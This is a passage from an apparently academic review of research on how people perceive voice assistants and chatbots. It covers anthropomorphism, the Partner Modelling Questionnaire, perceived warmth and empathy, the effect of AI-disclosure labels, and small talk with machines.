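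Age and gender made no difference to how human Alexa seemed. People who had bought the device themselves felt closer to it, but did not describe it as more human.

Respondents felt only modestly close to Alexa. On a scale from 1 to 7, the statement that they felt guilty when asking too much of Alexa averaged 1.90. The statement that they and Alexa would get on if Alexa were a person averaged 4.29, but someone can agree with that and still know that Alexa isn't a person.

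In the survey, the correlation between the human and machine traits people saw in Alexa was close to zero (0.02). Those who saw it as more human did not tend to see it as less mechanical, as they would have if they had placed it on a single line from machine to person. An owner could find Alexa both friendly and mechanical, and nothing in the answers suggests that this was unusual.

### Months of use

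The impression that an assistant is like a person may fade as people learn its limits, or grow as they get used to having it around. Pradhan and colleagues found both among their participants. One man said at first that using Alexa was like talking to a companion, but after three weeks he called it "a good object to have". Another participant first spoke of "company" and later of talking to a program. Two others felt odd or silly at first, but one came to describe "an invisible friend" and the other got into the habit of exchanging greetings with the assistant. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, which may be why Seymour and Van Kleek found no relation between length of ownership and any of their measures.

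In *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior*, a larger and longer study, Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues (2023) gave Amazon or Google speakers to students, most of them women of about 19, for nine months. They analysed the first four months, when the students could use the speakers as they liked. Asked directly what the assistant was to them, the students chose "information source" (6.06 out of 7) and largely rejected "friend" (1.20). But they averaged 2.26 out of 6 on a questionnaire about friendship between people, reworded for assistants and covering topics such as trust, attachment and frankness.

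Wienrich and colleagues conclude that users see assistants as friends far more than they admit or realise, but the figures support a weaker claim. With both scales converted to run from 0 to 100, the students scored about 3 on the direct question and 25 on the indirect one. The gap is real, but a score of 25 means that they still mostly disagreed. Someone can also agree that they trust an assistant without regarding it as any kind of friend.

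The researchers then sorted the students into a "friend" group of 40 and a "non-friend" group of 33. Over about eleven weeks, the average friendship score rose from 2.30 to 2.82 in the friend group and hardly changed in the other. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers formed the groups from the later scores. Students whose ratings happened to be high that week were more likely to be put in the friend group, which made their scores seem to have risen. Across all students, the average rose from about 2.0 to 2.2, a small but statistically reliable increase.

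The logs are more persuasive because they record what people did. Among the 48 students with complete logs, those in the friend group greeted the assistant or said goodbye about nine times on average, compared with 0.5 times in the other group. The researchers left one of the 48, an extreme case, out of some comparisons. The friend group also asked the assistant more questions about itself, such as how old it was or whether it had friends, but did not use it significantly more overall. They reported more loneliness too, which agrees with what the older participants said about living alone, although the study cannot establish whether the loneliness came first.

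### Being polite to a tool

Some people thank Alexa even though they call it a machine. Five of the seven participants in Pradhan and colleagues' study used polite words with it. One of them asked for her grocery list, then woke the device again to thank it. She explained, "I was always raised by my mother to say, thank you". She was describing a habit, and didn't suggest that Alexa would have minded if she hadn't thanked it.

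In the Illinois interviews, 18 of the 26 students reported no emotional attachment to an assistant, and one of them called it "a tool to answer questions". Nobody said outright that it could be a friend or playmate. One student insulted an assistant by comparing it to Napoleon when it failed, and complimented it when it finally got something right. Insults and compliments are social behaviour, but people can use them without thinking that the assistant is a person.

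Most of the apparent conflict arises because logs of "please" and "thank you" record how people act in the moment, while interviews record what they say when asked to reflect, such as "it's a tool."

Habit does not explain everything, however. Some of Pradhan and colleagues' participants felt at times that someone was there. One said she could think of Alexa as a person while it was answering her, but "when it's sitting there it's doing nothing. It's just an object". Another said that it felt like a person talking back, then quickly added that she knew it wasn't and was not crazy. These participants had an impression that depended on getting a reply, not a settled belief that Alexa had a mind. A conversation that responds badly can apparently undo that impression as quickly as a greeting creates it. When Alexa's chat feature asked questions without taking up the answers, two participants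 said it was like talking to a program or an object.

### Partner models

When people speak to an assistant, they judge how human it seems and also guess what it will understand. A speaker's beliefs about what their conversation partner can understand, know and do are called a partner model. Adults use one when they choose simple words for a small child. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) draws on an account in which people begin with a rough model, based on cues such as age or accent and on experience with similar partners, and replace it with a model of the particular individual if that is worth the effort.

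People's rough model of a machine tends to be unflattering. They treat it as a listener that may well misunderstand, so they simplify their sentences and pronounce words with exaggerated care, as one participant in the 2019 interviews did. They also respond to finer cues. Cowan and others (2019) found that people used more American vocabulary with a system that had an American persona than with one that had an Irish persona. To do this, speakers only had to expect the American system to understand American words better. They didn't need to believe that it came from America, or from anywhere.

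Researchers have usually inferred partner models from such word choices. But similar experiments sometimes find no effect, and it is then unclear whether the speaker's beliefs stayed the same or changed without affecting the wording. The questionnaire is meant to settle this by measuring the beliefs separately.

### The Partner Modelling Questionnaire

Doyle and colleagues began with the 266 word pairs from the 2019 interviews, added items from 44 existing questionnaires, and cut the total to 51 pairs. They then asked 390 people to rate the speech system they used most on a seven-point scale for each pair. They analysed the 356 usable sets of answers statistically to find pairs whose ratings rose and fell together. This left 23 pairs in three groups, known as factors.

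These factors depend on how people answered, unlike the eight themes from the interviews. "Warm–cold", "authentic–fake" and "social–transactional" belonged to the same factor, so people who found an assistant cold also tended to find it fake. Competence was largely separate, and its correlation with human-likeness was only 0.22.

A second round, with 117 people who had also taken part in the first, showed that the 23 pairs did not fit the three factors well enough. Doyle and colleagues removed five pairs and tested both versions on 254 new people. The shorter version fitted better, though on two of the usual measures of fit it still fell just short of the conventional standard. These are the 18 pairs that remain:

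| Factor | Word pairs | Internal consistency (α) | Correlation after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and dependability | competent–incompetent, dependable–unreliable, capable–incapable, consistent–inconsistent, reliable–uncertain, expert–amateur, efficient–inefficient, precise–vague, cooperative–uncooperative | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Human-likeness | human-like–machine-like, life-like–tool-like, warm–cold, empathetic–apathetic, personal–generic, social–transactional | 0.73 | 0.69 |
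| Communicative flexibility | flexible–inflexible, interpretive–literal, spontaneous–predetermined | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The last column comes from 106 people who completed the questionnaire again. Their ratings of human-likeness were the most stable of the three, so people seem to have a fairly settled opinion of how human-like an assistant is, at least when they already know it.

Flexibility is the weak point. Cronbach's alpha (α) indicates how consistently people answer the items that belong together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Doyle and colleagues put the low figure down to the small number of items. The standard formula lets us check this:

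α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of items and r the average correlation between them. With three items and an α of 0.47, r comes to about 0.23. Nine items that correlated equally weakly would reach 0.73, so the shortness of the scale does explain a good deal. But the same calculation gives about 0.31 for human-likeness and 0.45 for competence. The three flexibility pairs hang together less well than the others, and adding more pairs of the same quality would hide this without curing it. "Literal" and "predetermined" may simply be different complaints.

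The final version also omits some of what people said in 2019. "Authentic–fake" and "interactive–stop-start" were dropped for statistical reasons, and the second was the pair closest to the complaint about answers that end a conversation. None of the remaining pairs covers formality. An assistant could therefore improve its human-likeness score while users still found it formal and insincere.

### Why a tendency to anthropomorphise is something else

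The second group of 117 also completed a questionnaire that measures how readily a person anthropomorphises things in general, with questions about animals, nature and technology, such as the extent to which the ocean has consciousness. One might expect people who score high on it to find Siri more human-like.

None of the three factors correlated significantly with the general tendency to anthropomorphize. Doyle and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they had expected this. In their introduction, they present the lack of a correlation as predicted, but their formal hypothesis, which they rejected, was that all three factors would correlate positively with the tendency.

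There are good reasons to expect little relation between the two questionnaires. The general questionnaire measures a person's outlook on the world, mostly about minds and feelings, while the pairs in the Partner Modelling Questionnaire are about how one particular system communicates. A user who thinks that no machine could ever have a mind may still notice that one voice is warmer than another, and a user who readily attributes feelings to plants may find Siri stiff. Doyle and colleagues also point out that people rating how human-like a system is have to consider how it differs from humans as well as how it resembles them.

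The analysis included only 116 people, and a correlation of 0.18 elsewhere in the same data was not quite significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak link, though probably not a strong one. The result is consistent with Seymour and Van Kleek's finding that anthropomorphism was associated with closeness and trust, because their respondents attributed human traits to Alexa itself, not to things in general.

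### Equal totals, different partners

Suppose a user rates two invented assistants from 1 to 7 on each of the 18 pairs, with higher numbers for the more favourable word, and gives the same rating to every pair within a factor.

| | Competence (9 pairs) | Human-likeness (6 pairs) | Flexibility (3 pairs) | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6 each = 54 | 2 each = 12 | 2 each = 6 | 72 | 4.0 |
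| Assistant B | 3 each = 27 | 5 each = 30 | 5 each = 15 | 72 | 4.0 |

Both assistants have the same total, but the user has described two very different partners. Assistant A is dependable, cold and literal, rather like Siri and Alexa in the 2019 interviews. Assistant B is pleasant and adaptable but often gets things wrong. A warmer voice might help Assistant A, but it would not make Assistant B more accurate.

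The total also gives competence half the weight, because half the pairs belong to that factor. Averaging the three factor scores instead weights them equally, and gives A 3.3 and B 4.3. Neither method is uniquely correct, since any single score depends on a choice about how much weight to give warmth relative to reliability.

In the group of 116, how much people liked their speech system correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of its competence, but at only 0.24 with their ratings of its human-likeness. Part of that difference arises because the measure of liking included how useful and easy to use the system was. Annoyance correlated at −0.51 with competence and −0.42 with human-likeness, so people who found a system less human-like also tended to find it more irritating.

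The paper appeared in 2023, and nearly everyone in these samples was rating Siri, Google Assistant or Alexa. Voice assistants that run on language models are much less literal and predetermined than those were, so scores on the flexibility pairs should change first, but those pairs are the least reliable part of the questionnaire. Researchers also cannot use the questionnaire to measure how far an assistant falls short of a person, because Doyle and colleagues advise against rating human partners with it until someone has tested whether it works for them. It is also unclear what a score of five out of seven for being human-like would mean when the partner is human.

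## Warmth, interest and sincerity

Psychologists often describe impressions of other people along two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how capable they seem). A neighbour who cheerfully gives the wrong directions seems warm but not competent. Susan Fiske and her colleagues used the distinction to explain stereotypes about social groups, and researchers now apply it to machines.

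Users' answers to the Partner Modelling Questionnaire showed that judgements of warmth and humanness overlap for voice assistants. The two are easy to separate when judging people, because a cold person is still human. Someone who calls Siri cold may be describing how it speaks, or may partly mean that it is a machine. To tell which, researchers have to vary an assistant's behaviour separately from what people believe about it.

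### Politeness, empathy and relatability

Politeness means following the conventions of considerate speech, such as saying "please" and "you're welcome". A receptionist can be polite without seeming to care whether anyone gets an appointment. Empathy is a response to what another person feels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) divides it into recognising a feeling (cognitive empathy), sharing it (emotional empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). Warmth is broader than empathy, because someone can greet a visitor warmly before the visitor has shown any feeling. Relatability is also distinct, since a kind doctor may have nothing in common with a patient.

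Suppose a user asks for a song and the assistant answers "I love that song" in a cheerful voice. The tone is warm, and the words present the assistant as relatable, because loving a song involves having heard and enjoyed it. The remark isn't especially polite, since no convention calls for it, or empathic, since the user has expressed no feeling. A user who believes the assistant has never enjoyed anything will hear the friendly tone but think the statement is false.

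The assistant could say just as cheerfully, "You keep coming back to that one. Shall I play the rest of the album?" That reply shows interest in the user and makes no claim about the assistant's own tastes.

### Varying a chatbot's warmth and competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people's ratings of it when its competence varies independently. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show every combination of minimal, moderate and maximal warmth and competence, which gave nine versions. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, chatted with every version by text, not speech, on a topic such as biology or relationship advice, and rated each one on seven-point scales. They all knew they were chatting with an AI.

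The table gives the average change in each rating between the minimal and the maximal setting.

| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no reliable change |
| Closeness | +0.76 | +0.41 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustration | −0.74 | −2.16 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human but competence did not, which fits the way users' ratings grouped in the questionnaire. Competence did make it seem warmer, so an assistant that keeps getting things wrong may seem cold even if its manner is friendly.

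Human-likeness rose by 1.02 points between minimal and medium warmth, but the further rise at the maximal setting was too small to be reliable. Trust followed the same pattern. Adding more enthusiasm to a moderately friendly assistant would therefore do little to improve either measure.

Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence in ratings of how human or how frustrating the chatbot seemed, so extra warmth helped about as much whether the chatbot was competent or not. These results do not support their warning that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating.

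Another 57 participants talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Telling the chatbot to share the user's feelings raised its perceived warmth by 1.31 points, while telling it to show that it understood them raised warmth by only 0.32. Showing understanding raised trust by half a point, but sharing feelings had no reliable effect on trust. The language that makes a chatbot seem warm is also the language a sceptic would find hardest to believe, because it implies that the program has feelings.

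The minimal setting was deliberately cold, so these differences are probably larger than those between real products. Even so, participants changed their warmth ratings by nearly three points without changing their minds about what the chatbot was. Evidently, a partner can seem much warmer or colder even when people know it is a machine.

### Taking up what someone has said

For *Listening and Mirroring* (2026), Gomez, Khan and colleagues built a counsellor that people saw and spoke to in virtual reality, using a cascade based on GPT-4o mini. Twenty adults each had four short conversations with it and answered two moderately personal questions in each.

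In two of the four conversations, the counsellor was "verbally attuned": it was instructed to acknowledge the feeling behind an answer, refer to details the person had given and offer light reassurance. In the other two, it used neutral, professional language. It asked a relevant follow-up question in all four. It also copied the participant's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching in one conversation of each kind, so each person experienced every combination of language and movement.

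Participants rated the counsellor on 12 traits, including "supportive", "warm" and "caring", and the researchers added up the ratings to get an empathy score. The versions with attuned language averaged 51.3 and the neutral ones 44.4, a statistically significant difference. Copying the participant's movements had no significant effect on this score (49.2 with copying, 46.5 without). Copying may have made the counsellor seem more human, but that result fell just short of significance, and attuned language had no significant effect on humanness. Seeming to care and seeming human can apparently have different causes, at least when the partner has a visible body.

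The written comments fit the scores. Gomez and colleagues counted ten remarks about coldness or distance after neutral conversations and four after attuned ones. One participant called the neutral counsellor "much more interrogative". Both versions asked follow-up questions, so questions alone did not convey interest. Another participant felt "seen" when the attuned counsellor reused words from their answer. This is practical for an assistant that many people find disengaged, because it can reuse someone's words without claiming a life or feelings of its own.

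The study was small, one author coded the comments, and there was no human counsellor for comparison. The two styles may also have been rather similar in practice, since the attuned versions averaged 12.0 out of 21 on a check of how attuned the counsellor seemed, and the neutral ones averaged 10.2. In any version, the counsellor seemed unresponsive when it cut people off while they were thinking.

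### The sincerity objection

Some of the participants who called Siri and Alexa fake would presumably not have been won over by a better-phrased reply. Their complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Warmth signals concern for the listener.
2. A program has no concern for anyone.
3. Signalling a concern that one does not have is pretence.
4. Therefore a program's warmth is pretence.

Warmth signals concern in close relationships, but it can mean less elsewhere. Few customers who hear a friendly "have a nice day" think the cashier will later wonder how their day went. Kadambi and colleagues' participants similarly seem to have recognised the chatbot's friendly manner without feeling much closer to it, since the warmest settings raised perceived warmth by 2.83 points but closeness by only 0.76.

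Warmth is also an unreliable sign of sincerity between people. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024) tested synthetic voices as a way to keep speakers anonymous when they share personal stories. One listener, who had not been told that the voice was synthetic, heard little emotion in it and concluded that the story was "mostly made up", even though software had produced the delivery.

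Experiments with ratings can show whether people believe a program cares about anyone, but not whether it does. Most users seem to believe it doesn't. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews in which almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as "programmed". Most thought the real difference was that human empathy involves resonating with someone and caring about them. One said a chatbot "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy for someone else". Participants still did not dismiss everything a chatbot said, and they judged its outward behaviour separately from whether there was any empathy behind it.

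A stronger version of the objection holds that empathy is worthless if the recipient does not regard it as genuine. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to that view, points out that a parent's empathy is valuable to a child whether or not the child recognises it. The example is a good one, but by the same reasoning, a recipient's high ratings cannot make simulated empathy real. The experiments below therefore measure how warm a partner seems and do not establish whether it feels anything.

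The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an assistant that lacks concern must be pretending to have it. An actor who weeps on stage isn't deceiving the audience, because everyone knows it is a performance. One person interviewed about chatbots described knowingly joining in a similar pretence, saying "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because that is more comforting.

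It is much fairer to accuse an assistant of pretence when it talks about its own life, as in "I love that song", than when it comments on the user's situation, as in "That sounds exhausting". A comment on the user's situation can be apt whoever or whatever makes it. Gomez and colleagues' attuned counsellor relied mostly on such comments, though it also told one participant that it appreciated what they had shared.

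### The same words under a different label

If people discount warmth because they know it comes from a program, the same reply should seem warmer when they believe a person wrote it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same reply and changing only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or a program.

In text, the label usually has a modest effect. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people medical advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. The AI label lowered ratings of empathy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the label crediting both lowered them by almost the same amount. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

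Festor and colleagues varied both the real author and whether the text was labelled as written by a human or an AI. In their second experiment, 500 people rated relationship advice by humans and by GPT-4 on five-point scales. GPT-4's advice scored higher for recognising the reader's feelings (4.17 against 3.50), and the label had no reliable effect on that rating. The label did affect how much the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations", which averaged 3.41 for advice labelled human and 3.08 for advice labelled AI. The real author did not reliably affect that rating.

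This is roughly what a sensible reader would do, so the label's effect is not entirely prejudice against machines. Readers can tell from the text whether the writer has understood a problem, but "I've been through this too" is believable only from someone who could have had the same experience.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, show how readers respond without that information. German students exchanged typed answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Some replies came from real students and others from a language model playing invented students. When participants believed that the partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students (4.48) than to the real ones (3.85). The model's replies contained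 more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The sincerity objection fully applies here, because participants believed that the invented memories came from a real person's life.

Closeness averaged 3.72 when participants thought they were writing to an AI and 4.17 when they thought they were writing to a human. Probably 0.27 of that 0.45-point gap existed before they had read any personal answers, since subtracting the average rise during the exchange leaves starting points of about 2.69 and 2.96. Participants also wrote less to a supposed AI, 182 words compared with 198. The replies were prepared in advance, so this did not affect them, but in a live conversation a partner that gets shorter answers has less to respond to and may seem less interested.

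### Labels on voices and telephone calls

Experiments with speech find larger effects, though they measure different things. Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, played short Mandarin recordings to 53 people, some by human actors and some synthetic. They told about half of the listeners that every clip was human and the rest that every clip was AI. Listeners who were told the clips were human gave ratings 1.16 points higher for trust and 1.25 points higher for empathy on seven-point scales. These figures probably overstate the typical effect, because they appear to apply to the angry clips, which served as the baseline. For the sad clips, the published interaction would reduce the effect on empathy to about half a point. "Empathy" here seems to mean the listener's feeling for the speaker, not how caring the speaker sounded.

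In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received tightly scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who had been told were curt and saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

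The chatbot's behaviour cannot explain that fall, because only the disclosure changed. But purchases don't measure warmth, and people have reasons to end an automated sales call that don't apply to an assistant they chose to use. The result shows how strongly a label can affect behaviour in an unwelcome call, but we can infer little from it about how cold Alexa seems at home.

Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot had a much smaller effect in calls that offered people work. Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to different versions of a call from a chatbot dispatcher offering loads. Disclosure reduced the share of drivers who responded by about 11 percentage points but had no reliable effect on whether they seemed inclined to accept a load.

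Some versions added interjections and fillers, and opened the call with something like "Eh, that, uh… hello". Based on the estimates in Xu and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design"*, the drop from disclosure was only about 5.5 points with both additions, half the drop with the plain script. More natural speech may have made drivers care less that the caller was a machine. It may also have made the disclosure easier to miss, since the chatbot used a Chinese phrase meaning "intelligent customer service" and then introduced itself as the company's dispatcher.

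### How much is behaviour and how much is knowledge

When people compare a voice assistant with a person and know which is which, the difference in their ratings has two parts. Let *B* be the average effect of getting a human's behaviour instead of an AI's, and *L* the average effect of a "human" label instead of an "AI" label. If researchers test all four combinations, then

(human labelled human) − (AI labelled AI) = *B* + *L*.

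A positive total means that the person comes out ahead. The table applies this to the experiments that varied both.

| Experiment | Medium | Rating | *B* | *L* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | text | quality of advice | −0.59 | +0.31 | −0.28 |
| Festor and colleagues | text | shared feelings or situations | no reliable effect | +0.33 | about +0.3 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | text | closeness | −0.34 (not reliable) | +0.45 | +0.11 |

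In text, an AI's wording tends to improve how people rate it, while labelling it as AI tends to lower their ratings. Yin and others (2024) found that these effects cancelled out when people described a painful situation and received a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the AI's replies made people feel more heard, believing that an AI wrote the reply made them feel less heard, and with accurate labels there was no difference between AI and human replies. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), on support after verbal harassment, reports that people felt more heard by language models than by human supporters.

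Speech is different, because the voice can count against the AI as well. Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *The label effect in speech perception*, had 200 people rate extracts from novels, read by humans or by synthetic voices and labelled correctly or incorrectly. Listeners preferred human voices, and they preferred whatever carried a "human" label. They also rated synthetic voices labelled "human" above human voices labelled "AI-generated". With all four combinations, that comparison has a simple meaning:

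(AI labelled human) − (human labelled AI) = *L* − *B*.

The result was positive, so the label mattered more than the voice, accounting for over half of the total difference. This applies to people listening to good synthetic voices read prose aloud, without any conversation. Behaviour must have accounted for more with Siri and Alexa in 2019, since their voices were flatter and they did not ask "How are you?" back. No experiment has separated the effect of the label from that of voice and behaviour in a live spoken conversation with a current assistant, so the label's share there is unknown.

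The effect of knowing whether a partner is an AI or a human also differs from person to person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. They talked by text for five minutes, knowing which kind of partner they had. Among people who had wanted an AI, the AI scored 0.72 points higher than the human for empathy. Those who had wanted a human rated the two about equally. In an automated check, the AI's replies were rated equally empathic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference lay in how people received them.

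In Shi and colleagues' study, between 63 and 76 per cent of participants chose the AI over a human. In Wenger and colleagues' *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), people tended to choose a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged in a whole conversation than in the single exchange that Wenger and colleagues used. The human in Shi and colleagues' study was also a stranger, and someone who would rather type to an AI than to a stranger may still prefer a friend to both.

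Experience can weaken the effect of the label. After five minutes with the AI, Shi and colleagues' participants rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human then rated it as highly as the others had at the start. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure had a smaller negative effect on customers who had used AI before. The 2019 study of Siri and Alexa drew mostly on inexperienced users, so some of the coldness they reported may have reflected expectations they had had little chance to revise.

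## Small talk and what people want from conversation with a machine

People often show interest in one another through small talk, such as asking about a weekend or complaining together about the rain. It serves mainly to establish or maintain contact between speakers, not to pass on information. Transactional talk, such as buying a ticket, can stop once the task is done. Siri and Alexa failed at small talk in 2019 when they didn't return the question "How are you today?", since nobody needed the information. How much that matters depends on whether people want small talk from a machine.

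### What small talk does between people

In 1923 the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described "phatic communion", speech in which "ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words". He meant aimless, sociable talk, such as gossip among people working with their hands. In 1960 the linguist Roman Jakobson used "phatic" for speech that keeps the channel between speakers open, such as "Are you still there?" on the telephone.

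Bickmore and Cassell, in *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, describe four ways small talk might build trust. It keeps to safe subjects, so nobody risks embarrassment. Each speaker is expected to appreciate and agree with what the other says, which makes them seem like-minded. The quick exchange of short turns is pleasant in itself. Small talk also adds to common ground, which is what two speakers know and know that they both know. For example, once two strangers at a bus stop have agreed that the weather is dreadful, they both know that they both dislike it.

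Small talk can also serve a task. An estate agent who learns that a client drives a minivan can guess that the client has children and might want a larger home near good schools. Real conversations therefore often mix small talk with task talk, sometimes in the same remark.

### The same qualities, applied to a machine

In *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 students and staff at a university for about 40 minutes each. The interviewers first asked what made a good conversation with friends, acquaintances and strangers, and wrote down the qualities each person named. They then brought up machines and asked how each quality on the person's list would apply to a conversation with one.

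Participants described both social and transactional talk between people. One said of the transactional kind, "Once you achieve that you just move on." They drew on shared memories with close friends and did not mind silence, but with strangers they kept to subjects such as the weather and found silence uncomfortable. When asked about machines, they talked almost entirely about getting things done. They still valued mutual understanding, trust, listening and humour, but meant different things by these words when they applied them to machines.

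In conversations between people, both speakers built common ground, partly by noticing what the other person asked about. With a machine, common ground became personalisation, in which the software collects facts about the user and adapts to them. One participant who liked rugby imagined a machine that explained things through rugby comparisons, and thought this would give "the perception" of common ground. Another, who had said that people were "always trying to find a common ground", would be "quite upset" to have it with a computer. Personalisation falls short of the definition of common ground because the knowledge may not be mutual. An assistant may have stored the fact that someone likes rugby without the user knowing that it has.

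Trust in a person meant being able to confide in them. One participant thought that personal conversations with someone untrustworthy would be "quite disastrous", but said that with a machine, trust was "more about the security features that are built into it". Another wanted to know whether the machine was recording and who had access to the data. Both kinds of trust concern what happens to a secret. People learn whether a friend is discreet over years of talking, often by exchanging small confidences, but they can't find out what a company does with recordings by having pleasant conversations with its machine.

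In conversation between people, listening meant paying attention and "wanting to know what comes next", whereas for a machine it meant recognising the words correctly the first time, so that the user didn't have to "sit and repeatedly ask". Better speech recognition can fully meet the expectation for machines and still leave a user feeling that nobody is interested.

One participant called humour "fundamental to good conversation". However, participants saw humour from machines as a novelty that might make people want to keep using a device but wasn't essential. Another participant described Siri's jokes as "on the dad jokes level".

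Participants also doubted that anyone could be friends with an assistant, and not only because of its limited abilities. One said that a friend has the right to say no, whereas people expect an assistant to do as it is told. Another compared it to a hammer and saw no reason to want vulnerability or intimacy from a tool. Participants could imagine conversation with a machine helping people who were isolated, elderly or anxious, but expressed no wish for it themselves. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they wanted company from a machine. Several of the older people who tried Alexa in Pradhan and colleagues' study did enjoy its company.

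None of Clark and colleagues' participants talked to an assistant during the study. Thirteen had used one before, ten of them very infrequently, so most were judging from little experience of products such as Siri, which could not hold a social conversation. All rated their technical skill as at least intermediate. The order of the questions may also have sharpened the contrast, since people who have just described friendship are likely to find a smart speaker disappointing.

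The interviews are good evidence of what these people thought assistants were for in 2019, but much weaker evidence that people don't want social talk from a machine. Someone who has never had a decent chat with a machine may not expect one. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that low expectations may discourage people from using assistants socially. They also propose treating talk with machines as a separate kind of conversation.

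### Small talk from a simulated estate agent

In an early study, *Relational Agents* (2001), Bickmore and Cassell tested whether small talk from a machine builds trust. They used REA, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen.

REA's software kept a running estimate of its closeness to the user, and each topic had a minimum closeness, which was high for money. If the estimate was below the minimum for the next topic, the software added small talk until it had risen enough. After asking about bedrooms and access to the subway, for example, REA would remark that Boston was "more expensive than it used to be" and then ask what the user could afford. The remark also moved the conversation towards money.

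For the experiment, a hidden operator controlled REA, following scripts modelled on the software's output. Eighteen people, mostly students, played someone looking for a flat in Boston. Some talked to a version of REA that made small talk, and the others to a version that didn't. Small talk made essentially no difference to introverts' trust. Extroverts trusted the version without small talk less than introverts did, and small talk raised their trust to about the introverts' level. Small talk did not affect how much people offered for the flat.

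Bickmore and Cassell's second experiment had 58 participants, some of whom talked to REA by telephone and saw the flats but not REA. The telephone version is the closer parallel to a voice assistant. People found the conversation less tedious with small talk on the telephone, but more tedious with it face to face. Bickmore and Cassell suspected that REA's body caused the difference. REA smiled little and often glanced away, which may have looked unfriendly, and that would matter more in small talk than in a discussion of the flats.

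In the second experiment, extroverts again trusted REA more when it made small talk, but only face to face. Bickmore and Cassell also reinterpreted the first experiment in light of the second. They now thought that the businesslike script and the reserved body had together made REA seem introverted, and that people trust a partner who resembles them. If so, small talk had changed REA's apparent personality rather than building trust in the way they had proposed. In both media, though, extroverts liked REA more with small talk and introverts liked it more without.

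These results are suggestive at best. Bickmore and Cassell compared people by medium, script, personality and how much initiative they took, which left fewer than four people on average in each of the 16 combinations. Several of the differences they discuss, including the one in extroverts' trust, narrowly missed statistical significance. REA's scripts also responded to very little of what participants said, so the small talk lacked much of the give and take that is supposed to make it work.

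People talking to REA made 5.8 hesitations and other slips per 100 words. This is close to the 5.5 that earlier research found in face-to-face conversation between people, and well above the 0.8 to 1.8 for speech to computers. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but participants seem to have spoken to REA much as they would to a person, rather than in careful commands. They could do so and still be critical of its manner.

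### Dialogues with a perfect assistant

In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 205 native speakers of British English to write both sides of a conversation with a voice assistant that had no technical limitations. Participants did this for eight everyday situations, such as cooking alone or being unable to fall asleep, and for a ninth of their own choosing. They produced 1,835 dialogues, averaging 44 words each.

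Two-fifths of the participants (40.0 per cent) wrote at least one dialogue with chit-chat, which the researchers defined as informal, impersonal talk that the task did not require. One imagined assistant said, "Oh, dinner time, already? Where has the day gone?" About a fifth (20.5 per cent) at least once included talk about personal matters, such as trouble at work. Nearly everyone (91.7 per cent) used courtesies such as "please" or "good night".

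Most people wrote nine dialogues, so counting everyone who included something "at least once" can make it look more common than it was. The perfect assistant made small talk occasionally, with chit-chat in at most 13.7 per cent of the dialogues for any one situation and personal talk in at most 7.4 per cent. Between 14 and 33 per cent of the dialogues, depending on the situation, were plain requests that existing products could already handle.

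These results conflict with the interviews less than they first appear to. In the situations that participants chose themselves, 71.6 per cent treated the voice assistant as a helper with some initiative, 26.9 per cent treated it as a tool, and only three people made it a friend. More than half of all participants gave the assistant knowledge about the user, typically so that it could suggest a playlist from last time, which is what Clark and colleagues' participants meant by personalisation. A few went further, and in one dialogue the assistant showed pictures from last Halloween and named its favourite costume, as a friend might.

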